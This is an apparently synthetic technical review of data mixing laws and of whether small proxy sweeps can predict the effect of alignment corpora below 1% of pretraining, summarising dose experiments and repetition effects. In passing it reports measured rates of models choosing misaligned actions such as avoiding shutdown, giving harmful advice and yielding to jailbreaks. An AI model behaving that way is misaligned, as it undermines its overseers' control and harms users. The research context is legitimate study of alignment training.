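# Predicting the effect of small safety and alignment corpora from data mixing laws

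## How mixture sweeps work and why small corpora strain them

A data mixing law is a formula that predicts a language model's performance from the proportions of different kinds of text in its training data. The mixture has a large effect on the finished model, but trying many mixtures at full size is too expensive. Developers instead train a set of small models on different mixtures, fit the formula to the results, and use it to pick the mixture for the large model.

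Researchers developed data mixing laws using large sources such as web pages, code and books. Some developers now also want to add a small corpus of documents about safety or alignment to influence how the model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems, and found that extra documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Such a corpus may make up about one percent of the training text, or much less. It is far from clear that a formula fitted on large sources can reliably predict the effect of one so small.

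### Sources, shares and losses

A training source is a body of text with a common origin, such as GitHub, Wikipedia or a collection of books. Much of the literature calls this a "domain". A source's share is the fraction of training tokens (words or pieces of words) that comes from it. If a run uses 30 billion tokens and code has a share of 25%, the model reads 7.5 billion tokens of code.

The shares in a mixture cannot be negative and must add up to one. The set of all such mixtures is called the simplex. It is a line segment for two sources and a triangle for three, with the single-source mixtures at the endpoints or corners. Raising one share always lowers at least one other, so a sweep, meaning a set of runs that differ only in their mixture, never varies one source alone.

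Developers usually judge a model by its held-out loss. They keep some documents from each source out of training and measure how well the model predicts them, token by token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A lower loss means better prediction. At a loss of 2 nats per token, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. Developers calculate a separate loss for each source, and a mixture that improves the loss on code may worsen the loss on books.

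A proxy model is a small stand-in for the large target model that takes less compute to train. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, note that proxies only approximate how the target model responds to a mixture, so any search that relies on them has some bias. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, a mixing framework from the Allen Institute for AI, trained proxies and 1-billion-parameter targets on the same mixtures and compared how the mixtures ranked. The rank correlation was about 0.90 with 30-million-parameter proxies but 0.73 with 1-million-parameter proxies.

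But those correlations are for average performance over 52 tasks, and the effect of a single rare source may be harder to predict. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) warns that a small model's results on a small domain may indicate little or nothing about how a larger model will do there.

### The three steps

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) describes the standard method: sample mixtures from across the simplex, train small or medium models on them, fit a formula to the losses, and then minimize the formula. A small experiment in *Data Mixing Laws* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used three sources: code from GitHub, books from Books3, and web pages from Pile-CC.

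They first chose the mixtures, setting each source's share to a multiple of 12.5%, from 0 to 100%. Forty-five combinations add up to 100%, and 32 remained after they dropped the ones that would have used up all the text in some source. They trained on each mixture for 30 billion tokens and measured the loss on all three sources, which gave 96 losses.

They then modeled each source's loss as a constant plus an exponential of a weighted sum of the three shares, which takes five coefficients per source. A negative weight on books in the formula for web loss means that training on more books helps the model predict web pages. They fitted the coefficients on 24 of the mixtures and checked the predictions on the other eight, where the average error was 0.037 nats for GitHub, 0.007 for Books3 and 0.008 for Pile-CC. Always guessing the midpoint of the observed losses would have given errors of 0.88,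 0.13 and 0.10, so the formula captured most of the mixture's effect on loss.

In the last step, the developer decides how much each source's loss should count, adds up the predicted losses with those weights, and searches the triangle for the mixture with the lowest total. Evaluating the formula takes very little compute, so the search can cover thousands of mixtures that nobody has trained on.

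A larger target needs one more stage, because Ye and colleagues found that the ranking of mixtures shifts with model size and training length. They therefore extrapolated each mixture's loss to the target's scale before fitting the mixing law. They tested this with a 1-billion-parameter model on RedPajama, a public training set with seven sources. The model trained on the mixture that the law picked matched the default mixture's final performance after 73% of the training steps that the default needed.

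The method dates from 2024 and is still in use. Chen, Murray and colleagues compared the exponential form with five alternatives, including decision trees and Gaussian processes, on web text divided into 24 topics. The exponential form gave the best overall fit and the best final models, and they used it to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They also found that the number of proxy runs need only grow in proportion to the number of sources. They advise training at least 3(m + 1) proxies for m sources, or 12 for three sources and 75 for 24.

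### The shares that sweeps have covered

Ye and colleagues found the exponential form in a pilot with two sources. They trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on GitHub and Pile-CC, with GitHub at 25%, 37.5%, 50%, 62.5% and 75%. After they subtracted a constant from the loss, the logarithm of the remainder fell linearly as the share rose, as expected for an exponential. They therefore identified the form without testing any share below 25%. The later three-source grid went down to 12.5%, with no shares between that and zero. For RedPajama, they repeatedly halved each source's largest possible share until they reached a minimum step. They do not report the size of that step, so this sweep may have included shares below 12.5%.

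In *D-CPT Law*, the other early study, Que, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined continual pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a blend of general and specialized text. They used models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, six specialized fields, including code, law and music, and nine shares of specialized text: 0, 10, 20, 33, 50, 67, 80, 90 and 100%. They tested no shares between 0 and 10%, although their formula includes a small offset that keeps the predicted loss stable near zero. To check the formula on unseen shares, they fitted it to seven of the nine and predicted the other two, in all 36 combinations. It explained about 97% of the variation in the specialized loss. That is a good result, but every share they held back was one of the same nine, so the test doesn't show how accurate the formula is at 1%.

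Rare sources have much smaller shares than those in the grids. Over 95% of the training tokens of OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute, are web text, and Gu and colleagues put Wikipedia at less than 0.1%. An alignment corpus at about 1% has a larger share than Wikipedia, but still far below those in the grids. Ye and colleagues trained their models on about a million tokens per step, in sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. At that batch size, a source with a 12.5% share supplies about 30 sequences per step, while a source at 0.1% supplies roughly one every four steps.

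Small corpora also run out. Ye and colleagues excluded mixtures that would exhaust a source, and Que and colleagues had enough text in every field to avoid the problem. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, point out that mixing laws generally assume an unlimited supply from each source. If a corpus of 50 million tokens has a 1% share of a 100-billion-token run, the model trains on it 20 times, and the share no longer shows how much distinct text the model has seen.

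Some recent sweeps include smaller shares. Sedova and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models with one scarce source in the mixture, and for a mathematics corpus of 10 million tokens they tried 26 shares, none above 7.8%. But when they fitted their law, they gave the most weight to runs with high shares and many repetitions, so runs with shares near zero influenced the fit least.

Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) tested even smaller shares in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*. They mixed symbolic music, chemistry or mathematical proofs into the pretraining data of a 1-billion-parameter model at 0, 0.1, 1, 2 and 5% of 200 billion tokens. A law fitted to the music runs at up to 5% correctly predicted that a run at 10% would begin to overfit, meaning held-out loss would start to rise, after about 70 billion tokens. This is encouraging, and it shows that a sweep can include a share of 0.1%. But the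 law predicted the effect of a larger share from smaller ones, whereas a developer who has only a standard grid needs to predict the effect of a smaller share from larger ones.

### Is it only interpolation?

Ye and colleagues suggest that predictions should be good for any mixture, because shares lie between 0 and 1 and predicting a new mixture only means interpolating among mixtures already tried. Interpolation is usually easier than extrapolation, and they think this is why many different formulas predict the loss decently.

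Taken literally, the argument also covers a rare source, as long as the sweep includes runs at zero. (The two-source pilot did not, so for that sweep anything below 25% is extrapolation.) A share of 0.1% lies between 0 and 10%, the smallest non-zero share that Que and colleagues tested, but it is a hundred times smaller than 10% and 125 times smaller than the first step of the three-source grid. Interpolation works when the curve has no unexpected bends between neighbouring points, and a gap of two orders of magnitude could easily contain some.

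Suppose the held-out loss on a rare source is 3.0 nats at a share of zero and 2.0 nats at 10%. At a share of 0.1%, the loss would be 2.99 if it falls in a straight line, might be 2.5 if the first few documents teach the model the most, and would still be 3.0 if the model learns nothing until the share passes some higher threshold. All three curves pass through both measured points, so the sweep can't show which one is right.

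That many formulas fit well is a problem for small corpora, although Ye and colleagues count it as an advantage. Que and colleagues compared five formulas, and four of them explained between 97.7% and 98.0% of the variation in the specialized loss. Scores this close give little reason to choose one formula over another, yet formulas that give similar predictions at 10% and above can still give very different ones at 0.1%. Ye and colleagues also caution that trial mixtures crowded into a small region can hardly support a law for the whole simplex. A standard grid has the opposite problem, since it covers most of the simplex but leaves out the strip where a small corpus would sit.

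### What the sweep has to decide

A developer with a small corpus must first decide whether to include it. That depends on the difference between a run with a realistic dose of the corpus and a zero-dose run, which is identical except that it contains none of the corpus. The minimization step helps little if it weights each loss by the size of the source, because a source at 0.1% of the mixture then gets a thousandth of the total weight and barely moves the minimum. The developer has to specify separately how much the corpus matters. Held-out loss on alignment documents also measures only how well a model predicts such documents. How the model behaves is a separate measurement, and it is the one Tice and colleagues reported.

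Adding the corpus to the training mixture requires choosing its share of the tokens. Raising that share from 0.1% to 1% takes ten times as many tokens, which means either writing far more documents or repeating the same ones. Whether the increase is worthwhile depends on the slope of the curve between those two shares, but the 2024 grids have no points in that range.

The developer also has to judge how far to trust the answer. Large changes in share alter the loss by a tenth of a nat or more, so an average error of 0.007 nats, as in the Books3 predictions, is small by comparison. But if a share of 0.1% lowers the loss by only 0.01 nats (again an illustration), the same error is most of the effect, and variation between random seeds will add some noise. The developer needs to know the error near the share in question, which an average over a grid with steps of 12.5% does not provide.

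## What doses of alignment data have been tried

Since the early mixing-law grids, several groups have trained models directly on alignment documents. Most tested whether such documents help, and only a few also varied the amount.

### One percent of pretraining

Tice and colleagues pretrained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text. In a final stage called midtraining, they trained the models on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents. They also trained one model on synthetic documents, written by other language models, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages.

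The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The misaligned action is tempting because it would serve almost any goal, for instance by letting the AI avoid shutdown. The team had generated documents about AIs in similar scenarios for 2,671 of the questions, roughly 2,800 aligned ones per question, and none for the other 1,503.

The drop in misalignment from 45% to 9% mentioned earlier was on questions with matching synthetic documents, compared with a baseline model trained without the synthetic documents. On questions without matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. This second drop matters more because memorizing scenarios from the documents can't explain it.

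The baseline model was trained without the synthetic corpus, but a blocklist for AI-related text flagged 9.3% of its pretraining data. A model trained without the flagged text chose the misaligned action 31% of the time on the matched questions. The 1% dose of synthetic data was therefore added to a much larger body of related text, and the same dose might have a larger or smaller effect in a different web corpus.

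Most of the benefit remained after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned every model on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Without a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), the baseline then chose the misaligned action 34.9% of the time on the matched questions, while the alignment model did so 13.2% of the time. The gap between them narrowed from about 36 percentage points before post-training to about 22 after it.

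Other kinds of post-training may erase more of the effect. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a follow-up to this experiment, found that the effects tend to disappear when post-training teaches the model to reason.

### The same documents at different times

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the alignment documents late in training. They trained one model on the documents only during midtraining. They made another through continued pretraining, training the finished baseline on 1 billion more tokens, half from alignment documents and half repeated from midtraining. Each model trained on about 500 million alignment tokens, an eleventh as many as the end-to-end model.

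The table gives each dose as a share of all tokens used before post-training, along with the rate of misaligned choices on the questions that have matching documents.

| Model | Alignment tokens | Share of whole run | Share while present | Misaligned, base model | Misaligned, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| End-to-end | 5.5 billion | 1% | 1% | 9.2% | 13.2% |
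| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 0.09% | 1% | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Continued pretraining | 0.5 billion | 0.09% | 50% | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Among the base models, both small doses did better than the large one, but after post-training the large dose did best. Either extra documents hurt base models and help assistants, or something other than the amount affected the results. The results at 0, 0.09% and 1% therefore may not form a dose curve.

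The two late models show that timing matters a lot. They were trained on the same amount of the same data, so a data mixing law, which takes only the share of each data source as input and not when it is used, would predict the same result for both. Yet their misalignment rates after post-training differed by nine points. The end-to-end and continued-pretraining models differed by only two points, although one was trained on eleven times as many alignment documents as the other. The effect of timing here includes the effect of concentration, because the documents made up 1% of midtraining but half of the final billion tokens.

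The timing of the synthetic documents even changed the direction of their effect. In a parallel set of runs, the documents showed AIs behaving badly. Models trained on them only at the end chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time after post-training, ten points above the baseline. The model trained with them at 1% of the data throughout did so 27% of the time, eight points below the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

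A developer can't predict the effect of a 0.3% dose from these runs. A dose curve needs several amounts under one fixed schedule, and each schedule here has only one non-zero amount. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once. The standard errors on 13.2% and 15.2% are 1.5 and 0.7 points, and they come from rewording the questions and swapping the order of the answers. Variation between training seeds would add to them. With a system prompt that tells the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the two models' rates are nearly equal, at 9.3% and 9.4%.

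Cost is the main reason for the missing points. One end-to-end run takes about 20,000 hours on H100-class GPUs, or about $35,000, so ten doses would cost about $350,000 before any repeats. A dose curve for continued pretraining would be far cheaper, because each run adds only a billion tokens to an existing model, but it would only measure the effect of documents added at the end of training.

There is some evidence that less than 500 million tokens would have been enough. Tice and colleagues tested their models every 8.4 billion tokens during midtraining and found that misalignment usually reached its final level early in the stage. By the first test, a model getting 1% alignment documents had trained on only about 84 million tokens of them in midtraining. But midtraining also introduced multiple-choice questions, the format of the test, which may explain some of the early change.

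A token count is also hard to interpret without a description of the corpus. Tice and colleagues tried 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI, more than the late models' 500 million. The fiction reduced misalignment much less than the targeted documents did. The researchers suspect that most of the tokens in stories describe plot and scenery, or that the lessons don't carry over from everyday fiction to high-stakes decisions.

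### Equal doses, early and late

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, separated the timing of alignment data from its amount more carefully. They wrote a constitution of 35 principles for an AI assistant and had a language model write short first-person reflections on web documents based on those principles. They added reflections to about a tenth of all documents, inserting each at a random point in its document. The reflections averaged only 53 tokens each and totaled 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of a 500-billion-token run.

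One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another was trained on them only in the final stage. Both then received the same fine-tuning. The early model chose the risky action in moral dilemmas about 19 percentage points less often than the late one, and scored about 14 points higher on hard questions about following the constitution. The late model was more robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests.

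So early exposure worked better for values, while late documents changed the base models most in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. The two results don't contradict each other, since the corpora and tests differ, but they mean that a developer can't apply a timing rule from one corpus to another.

A third model was trained on every reflection twice, once during pretraining and once at the end. This doubled the dose to about 5.4 billion tokens but also changed the schedule, so any difference in results could come from either, as in the comparison between the end-to-end and midtraining-only models.

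Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, containing about the same share of reflections. Including reflections from the start lowered the rate of risky choices by only about 2 points compared with including none, against 18 points in the larger run. A developer who used the small model as a proxy would have concluded that the corpus has almost no effect on this measure. It's hard to say why the effect grew, because the larger run had a bigger model, five times as much text and about five times as many reflections.

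Minder and colleagues tested several doses on one schedule, though in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They fine-tuned each model on 300,000 conversations, of which 0, 5, 10, 30 or 60% were about safety. Jailbreak success fell sharply as the safety fraction rose from 0 to 5%, and only modestly beyond that. The fraction had little effect on the dilemmas or on constitution following, where the models trained on reflections from the start did better at every safety fraction.

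The smallest non-zero dose in the sweep was 5%, or 15,000 conversations, and most of the improvement on jailbreaks had already happened by then. The curve could have flattened at 4% or at 0.1%, so the sweep doesn't show whether less than 5% would be enough. A later test has a similar gap. Training on chemistry lessons raised the success rate of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in safety conversations equal to 5% of the lessons, the smallest amount reported, brought it back to about 2%.

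In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a similar method with even shorter insertions. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and followed every short segment of text with a label marking it as safe or unsafe. The model resisted attacks better than a baseline without labels. They tested only one dose besides zero, so the results can't determine the shape of the dose-response curve.

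### Sweeps in midtraining

The longest series of doses comes from midtraining, where each run is short enough to repeat many times.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on nine different amounts of synthetic text, from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens. The documents describe AI systems that misbehave only in a "quarantine" context, marked by an invented token, and behave well elsewhere. They then fine-tuned each resulting model on harmful advice inside that context and tested whether the bad behavior also appeared outside it.

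Ten million tokens had little effect. From 100 million upward, misalignment was well below the baseline, which had the same fine-tuning prompts but no such documents. Models gave harmful advice in 49% of cases at baseline, 26% at 300 million tokens (the lowest rate), and 38% at 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that with enough documents, models learn the examples of misbehavior more strongly than the condition attached to them. If so, a corpus about well-behaved AI might not show the same rise at high doses.

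The error bars show variation across five versions of the fine-tuning data, but not across midtraining runs, because each dose had only one. For their main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had also trained a separate model on 300 million tokens from a different draw of documents, and it gave harmful advice in 21% of cases rather than 26%. The rise from 26% to 38% is more than twice this five-point difference between runs at the same dose, so it is probably real, but the location of the minimum is uncertain.

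Baines and colleagues ran a sweep using an invented job, in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading voyages to crews. Their synthetic documents describe dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules rather than picking the cheapest crew. After midtraining, they fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the lowest price lead to the same crew, then tested them on cases in which the two lead to different crews. For the control models, they replaced the charter documents with an equal amount of ordinary text.

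The table shows how often the models chose the charter's crew, with the control in brackets.

| Tokens of charter documents | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GLM-4.5-Air (110B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18% (21%) | – | – |
| 5 million | 39% (29%) | 48% (40%) | – |
| 19 million | 49% (18%) | 46% (32%) | – |
| 50 million | 65% (22%) | 62% (26%) | – |
| 190 million | – | 75% (43%) | 90% (37%) |
| 1 billion | – | – | 89% (no control) |

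This is the closest published result to a dose curve for alignment documents. The 12-billion-parameter model's lead over the control grows from zero at 1 million tokens to 43 points at 50 million. The largest model does not improve beyond 190 million tokens, though at 90% it has little room to do so.

The four 27-billion-parameter controls give a rough idea of the noise. They were trained on no charter documents, yet their scores range from 26% to 43%. The extra ordinary text could explain some of that spread, but the scores don't rise or fall steadily with the amount of text, which looks more like chance. An eight-point lead at 5 million tokens is well within that spread, and Baines and colleagues trained only one model per cell.

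A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 1, 5 or 50 million tokens of charter documents chose the charter's crew 11 or 12% of the time at every dose, about the same as its controls. Someone who swept doses only on that model would have predicted that charter documents have no effect at any dose.

Even the larger models' curves depend on the fine-tuning that follows midtraining. When Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples to favor the cheapest crew, the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models chose the charter's crew less than 10% of the time at every dose. The largest model chose it 17% of the time after a billion tokens of charter documents. A developer who used that fine-tuning would find an almost flat curve and might conclude that midtraining data hardly matters.

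### The gap below one percent

No published sweep appears to measure how the effect of alignment data changes at shares below 1%. Some individual runs used shares in that range, but none of these studies varied the share between zero and 1% while holding the schedule fixed. The table lists the studies that tried at least two non-zero doses.

| Study | Non-zero doses | Alignment share while present | Parameters | Measure | Training runs per dose |
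|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 0.5 and 5.5 billion tokens | 1% or 50% | 6.9 billion | Misaligned choices in two-option questions | 1 per schedule |
| Minder and colleagues, pretraining | 2.7 and 5.4 billion tokens | 0.55% when spread over the whole run | 3 billion | Constitution following, risky choices, jailbreaks | 1 per schedule |
| Minder and colleagues, fine-tuning | 15,000 to 180,000 conversations | 5, 10, 30 and 60% | 3 billion | Same three | 1 |
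| O'Brien and colleagues | Nine, from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens | About 50% | 120 billion | Harmful advice and broader misalignment | 1, except 2 at 300 million |
| Baines and colleagues | Six, from 1 million to 1 billion tokens | 50% | 4 to 110 billion | Choice of the charter's crew | 1 |

The two midtraining sweeps vary the number of tokens while the mixture stays at about half alignment documents and half ordinary text. A larger dose therefore means a longer stage, not a richer mixture, whereas a mixing law needs runs of equal length with different shares. (The choice between share and token count is the subject of the next section.)

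A developer also cannot convert these doses into shares of the whole run and use them in a mixing law. Base models like Gemma 3 have already been trained on trillions of tokens, so 50 million tokens of charter documents are less than 0.01% of the total. A law fitted on shares of tens of percent would treat that share as practically zero, yet those documents raised the 12-billion-parameter model's charter choices from 22% to 65%. The documents came at the end of the run in concentrated form, and there is no reason to expect the same effect from 50 million tokens scattered throughout pretraining.

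Pooling the studies doesn't help either, because the pretraining runs at 0.09%, 0.55% and 1% used two different corpora, three different schedules and tests that don't share a scale. A line fitted to their results would mostly reflect those differences.

The missing sweep is feasible. Baek and colleagues have already tested a share as low as 0.1%, though not with alignment documents. Minder and colleagues estimate that pretraining their 1.7-billion-parameter model took about 790 GPU-hours, so 25 such runs would use about as much compute as one end-to-end run by Tice and colleagues. However, the alignment data barely changed the 1.7-billion-parameter model's results on the moral dilemmas, so a sweep of small models would need a measure that does change at that size, such as constitution following or held-out loss.

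## Choosing what to vary: share, tokens, documents or passes

A developer who runs the missing sweep on small models first has to translate the dose. The planned run may be thousands of times longer than the proxy runs, and there are four ways to describe how much of the corpus goes into it: its share of the training tokens, its token count, its number of distinct documents, and its number of passes, or complete readings of the corpus. One equation links them:

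share × run length = tokens from the corpus = distinct documents × tokens per document × passes

If the small corpus keeps the same share of the mix and the run is 2,500 times shorter, the number of training tokens from that corpus also falls 2,500-fold. The proxy model then trains on fewer of the documents, makes fewer passes over each one, or both.

### One dose in two runs

A hypothetical but plausible corpus has 500 million tokens in 500,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. If its share of a 5-trillion-token run is 0.1%, the model trains on 5 billion tokens from it, which is ten passes through the corpus.

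A proxy run of 2 billion tokens at the same share draws only 2 million tokens from the corpus, or 0.004 of a pass. The proxy trains once on 2,000 documents and never on the other 498,000. To make ten passes over the corpus at that share, the developer has to cut it to 200,000 distinct tokens, or about 200 documents.

| Run | Share | Tokens from the corpus | Distinct documents | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
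| Target, 5 trillion tokens | 0.1% | 5 billion | 500,000 | 10 |
| Proxy, same share, full corpus | 0.1% | 2 million | 2,000 | 0.004 |
| Proxy, same share and passes | 0.1% | 2 million | 200 | 10 |
| Proxy, same documents | 25% | 500 million | 500,000 | 1 |
| Proxy, same tokens | 250% (impossible) | 5 billion | 500,000 | 10 |

If a proxy model trains on every document in the small corpus once, the corpus makes up a quarter of its training data. That share is as large as those in the standard grids, so the run can't test a small share.

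Share alone is a poor description of a dose. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek and colleagues) cut a 300-million-token music corpus down to 30 million and 3 million tokens and mixed each version into pretraining. In a run of 200 billion tokens, a 0.1% share means two-thirds of a pass over the largest version, about seven passes over the middle one and 67 over the smallest. After 40 billion tokens of pretraining, mixing in music improved the final music loss for all three. From 120 billion tokens on, the benefit kept growing for the largest version but shrank for the other two, and in some cases mixing did harm.

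Two runs can match on all four quantities and still differ in timing, which mattered a great deal for the late-trained models of Tice and colleagues. Baek and colleagues saw something similar with the 30-million-token version. Adding it only in the last 20 billion tokens, at 1%, worked better than spreading it over the whole run at any share they tried. One of those shares, 0.1% of 200 billion tokens, gave the same token count and number of passes as the late addition.

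Distinct documents are also hard to count. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), texts with the same meaning but different wording act increasingly like exact copies as models grow, while small models respond mainly to the wording. Many alignment corpora are synthetic, and a language model that writes 500,000 documents from a few hundred prompts will repeat itself a lot. The small proxy model may therefore benefit more from the corpus's varied wording than the larger target model does.

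### What happens when passes don't match

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, tested whether a change in the number of passes explains why mixtures tuned on short runs often fail on long ones. They mixed WikiText, about 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, with a large web crawl, and looked for the share of WikiText that gave the lowest held-out loss on WikiText. They varied the share in steps of about five percentage points, at the target length of 3.74 billion tokens and at four shorter lengths down to a sixteenth of it. They tested five model sizes between 30 million and 1.17 billion parameters, and repeated everything with biomedical abstracts from PubMed in place of WikiText.

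Zhou and colleagues ran the short sweeps in two ways. In one, the short runs could draw on all of WikiText, as in ordinary practice. In the other, they cut the corpus by the same factor as the run, so that a run with a sixteenth of the tokens had a sixteenth of the documents. Every share then gives the same number of passes as in the full run. Both versions used the same model sizes and the same kind of sweep, which isolates the effect of cutting the corpus.

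For the 1.17-billion-parameter model, the best share of WikiText in the ordinary short sweep was 100%, which was reasonable for a short run because it meant only two passes over the corpus. In the full run, 100% would mean 32 passes, and the best share was 15%. The sweep with matched passes gave 5%. Matching passes therefore reduced the error from 85 percentage points to 10 on WikiText, and from 70 to 15 on PubMed.

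The ordinary method can catch up if the developer runs the sweep at several training lengths and extrapolates the trend. With four lengths, its error for the largest model on WikiText fell to about one point, compared with 11 for the matched version. But for each mixture, training at all four lengths takes 94% as many tokens as the target run, while training at only the shortest takes 6%. When Zhou and colleagues mixed both scarce corpora with web text, one short length was no longer enough, even with matching, but two lengths were enough to find the best mixture for a 757-million-parameter model.

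Picking 5% when the best share is 15% is wrong by a factor of three, even though an error of ten points is small next to 85. For both corpora and all five model sizes, the shortest matched sweep underestimated the best share of the scarce corpus. This is probably because matching the passes leaves the model with fewer distinct documents, so the same share helps less. The shortest runs also had only a sixteenth of the tokens per parameter, which may have contributed. Zhou and colleagues cite the smaller number of distinct documents to explain why matching made the prediction worse for their 30-million-parameter model, where the sweep gave 20% WikiText when the best share was 75%.

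### Two hundred documents are too few

The smallest subsample in the matched sweeps had about 7.3 million distinct tokens, 36 times as many as the 200,000 in the example's 200 documents, and it was already too small for the smallest model. A proxy run that makes ten passes over 7.3 million distinct tokens at a share of 0.1% would need 73 billion tokens in total.

A small sample of documents can also miss whole topics. If 1% of the documents in a corpus are about an AI that faces shutdown, a random draw of 200 will contain two of them on average, and 13% of draws will contain none. At one scenario per document, 200 documents could cover at most 7% of the 2,671 test scenarios that the corpus of Tice and colleagues covered. Two draws of 200 could easily give different results at the same dose, on top of the usual seed noise.

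The effect of repetition also doesn't always grow with the number of passes. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that, when repeated documents took up a fixed share of compute, general loss was worst when a medium-sized set was repeated a medium number of times. A small set repeated many times did less damage, and the most harmful combination changed with model size. Ten passes could therefore be close to the worst case for a proxy model and far from it for the target. Those experiments gave 10% of the compute to repeated documents, so the damage to general loss at 0.1% should be much smaller, but it is still risky to carry a pass count from one model size to another.

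I don't expect matched passes to be usable in a 2-billion-token proxy when the corpus's share is 0.1%. A larger share or a longer run makes the method more plausible. At a share of 1%, a run of 7.3 billion tokens is enough to keep the 7.3 million distinct tokens in the smallest subsample.

Limiting the number of passes doesn't solve the problem. Olmix (Chen et al.) limits a source's share to the allowed number of passes times its available tokens, divided by the run length, and recommends applying this limit when searching for the best mixture. With ten passes allowed, the limit in the example is 0.1% for the target and 250% for the proxy, so it never affects the proxy. The limit keeps the developer from choosing a share that the corpus can't supply, but proxies that never repeated a document still provide no information about what ten passes do.

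### A mixing law that includes passes

A developer who can't match the number of passes can try to model their effect. Sedova and colleagues built a law for one scarce corpus mixed with unlimited generic text. If *h* is the scarce corpus's share of the mix, *T* is the run length in tokens, and *D* is the number of distinct tokens in the corpus, the number of passes is *r* = *hT*/*D*.

The first part of the law discounts repeated tokens. It replaces the tokens drawn from the corpus with a smaller number of equivalent fresh ones:

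fresh equivalent = *D* × [1 + *r*₁(1 − e^(−(*r* − 1)/*r*₁))]

The first pass counts in full, the next few count almost in full, and later ones add less and less. The fitted constant *r*₁ controls how quickly the benefit of each extra pass shrinks. For example, if *r*₁ were 10, ten passes would be worth about 6.9 passes over fresh text, and no number of passes could be worth more than 11.

The second part adds the generic text to get the total effective data, *U*:

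*U* = (1 − *h*)*T* + *τ* × fresh equivalent

Here *τ* is the value of a token from the scarce corpus relative to a generic token, for the purpose of predicting the scarce corpus. Generic tokens get no discount because they never repeat. The predicted held-out loss on the scarce corpus is

loss = *E* + *A*/*U*^*α* + *γh*

*E* is the loss that no amount of data can remove, *A* and *α* describe how loss falls as effective data grows, and *γh* is a penalty that rises linearly with the share. This version has six fitted constants and works for one model size. A version with nine constants adds a term that falls as the model grows, and it multiplies the data term by a power of model size, because larger models reach lower losses but overfit a scarce corpus sooner.

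Fitting such a law requires varying more than the share. With one corpus and one run length, the number of passes is proportional to the share, so no fit can separate their effects. Sedova and colleagues could separate them because they also varied corpus size.

When fitted to the first half of training and used to predict the second half, the six-constant version explained 95% of the variation in loss for German text mixed with English, 88% for mathematics and 71% for a set of high-quality web pages. A version that treated repeated tokens as new explained 78%, 78% and 14%. The six-constant version also picked the share more accurately. Its median error was a factor of about 1.2 for German, 1.3 for mathematics and 3 for the web pages, compared with about 4, 10 and 4 for the other version.

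Predicting a larger model was harder. Sedova and colleagues fitted the nine-constant version to smaller models and used it to choose mixtures for the largest. The chosen share was typically off by a factor of only about 1.4 for German and 1.5 for mathematics, but the best mixtures would have reached the same loss with 58% fewer tokens for German and 24% fewer for mathematics. For French and Swahili, the shares predicted to be best fell outside the tested range.

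The evidence is thinner still for small shares. The smallest corpora had 10 million distinct tokens, 50 times as many as the 200-document corpus. The language sweeps started below one pass. For the largest German model, which trained on about 54 billion tokens, one pass over the smallest corpus is a share of 0.09%, so the sweep probably included shares near 0.1%. But those runs count least in the fit. Each run's weight is its share times its number of passes, with a minimum of 0.01, so a run at 50% with ten passes gets 500 times the weight of a run at 0.1% with ten passes. The percentages of explained variation use the same weights, so they barely measure accuracy at 0.1%.

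The law is also meant only for runs with at least one full pass. This includes the target run in the example, but not the proxy with 0.004 of a pass or a zero-dose run. Setting the share to zero in the formula gives the unused corpus a slightly negative amount of effective data. A developer deciding whether to include the corpus at all needs a comparison with a zero-dose run, which is outside the law's intended range.

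### Carrying a pass count to a larger model

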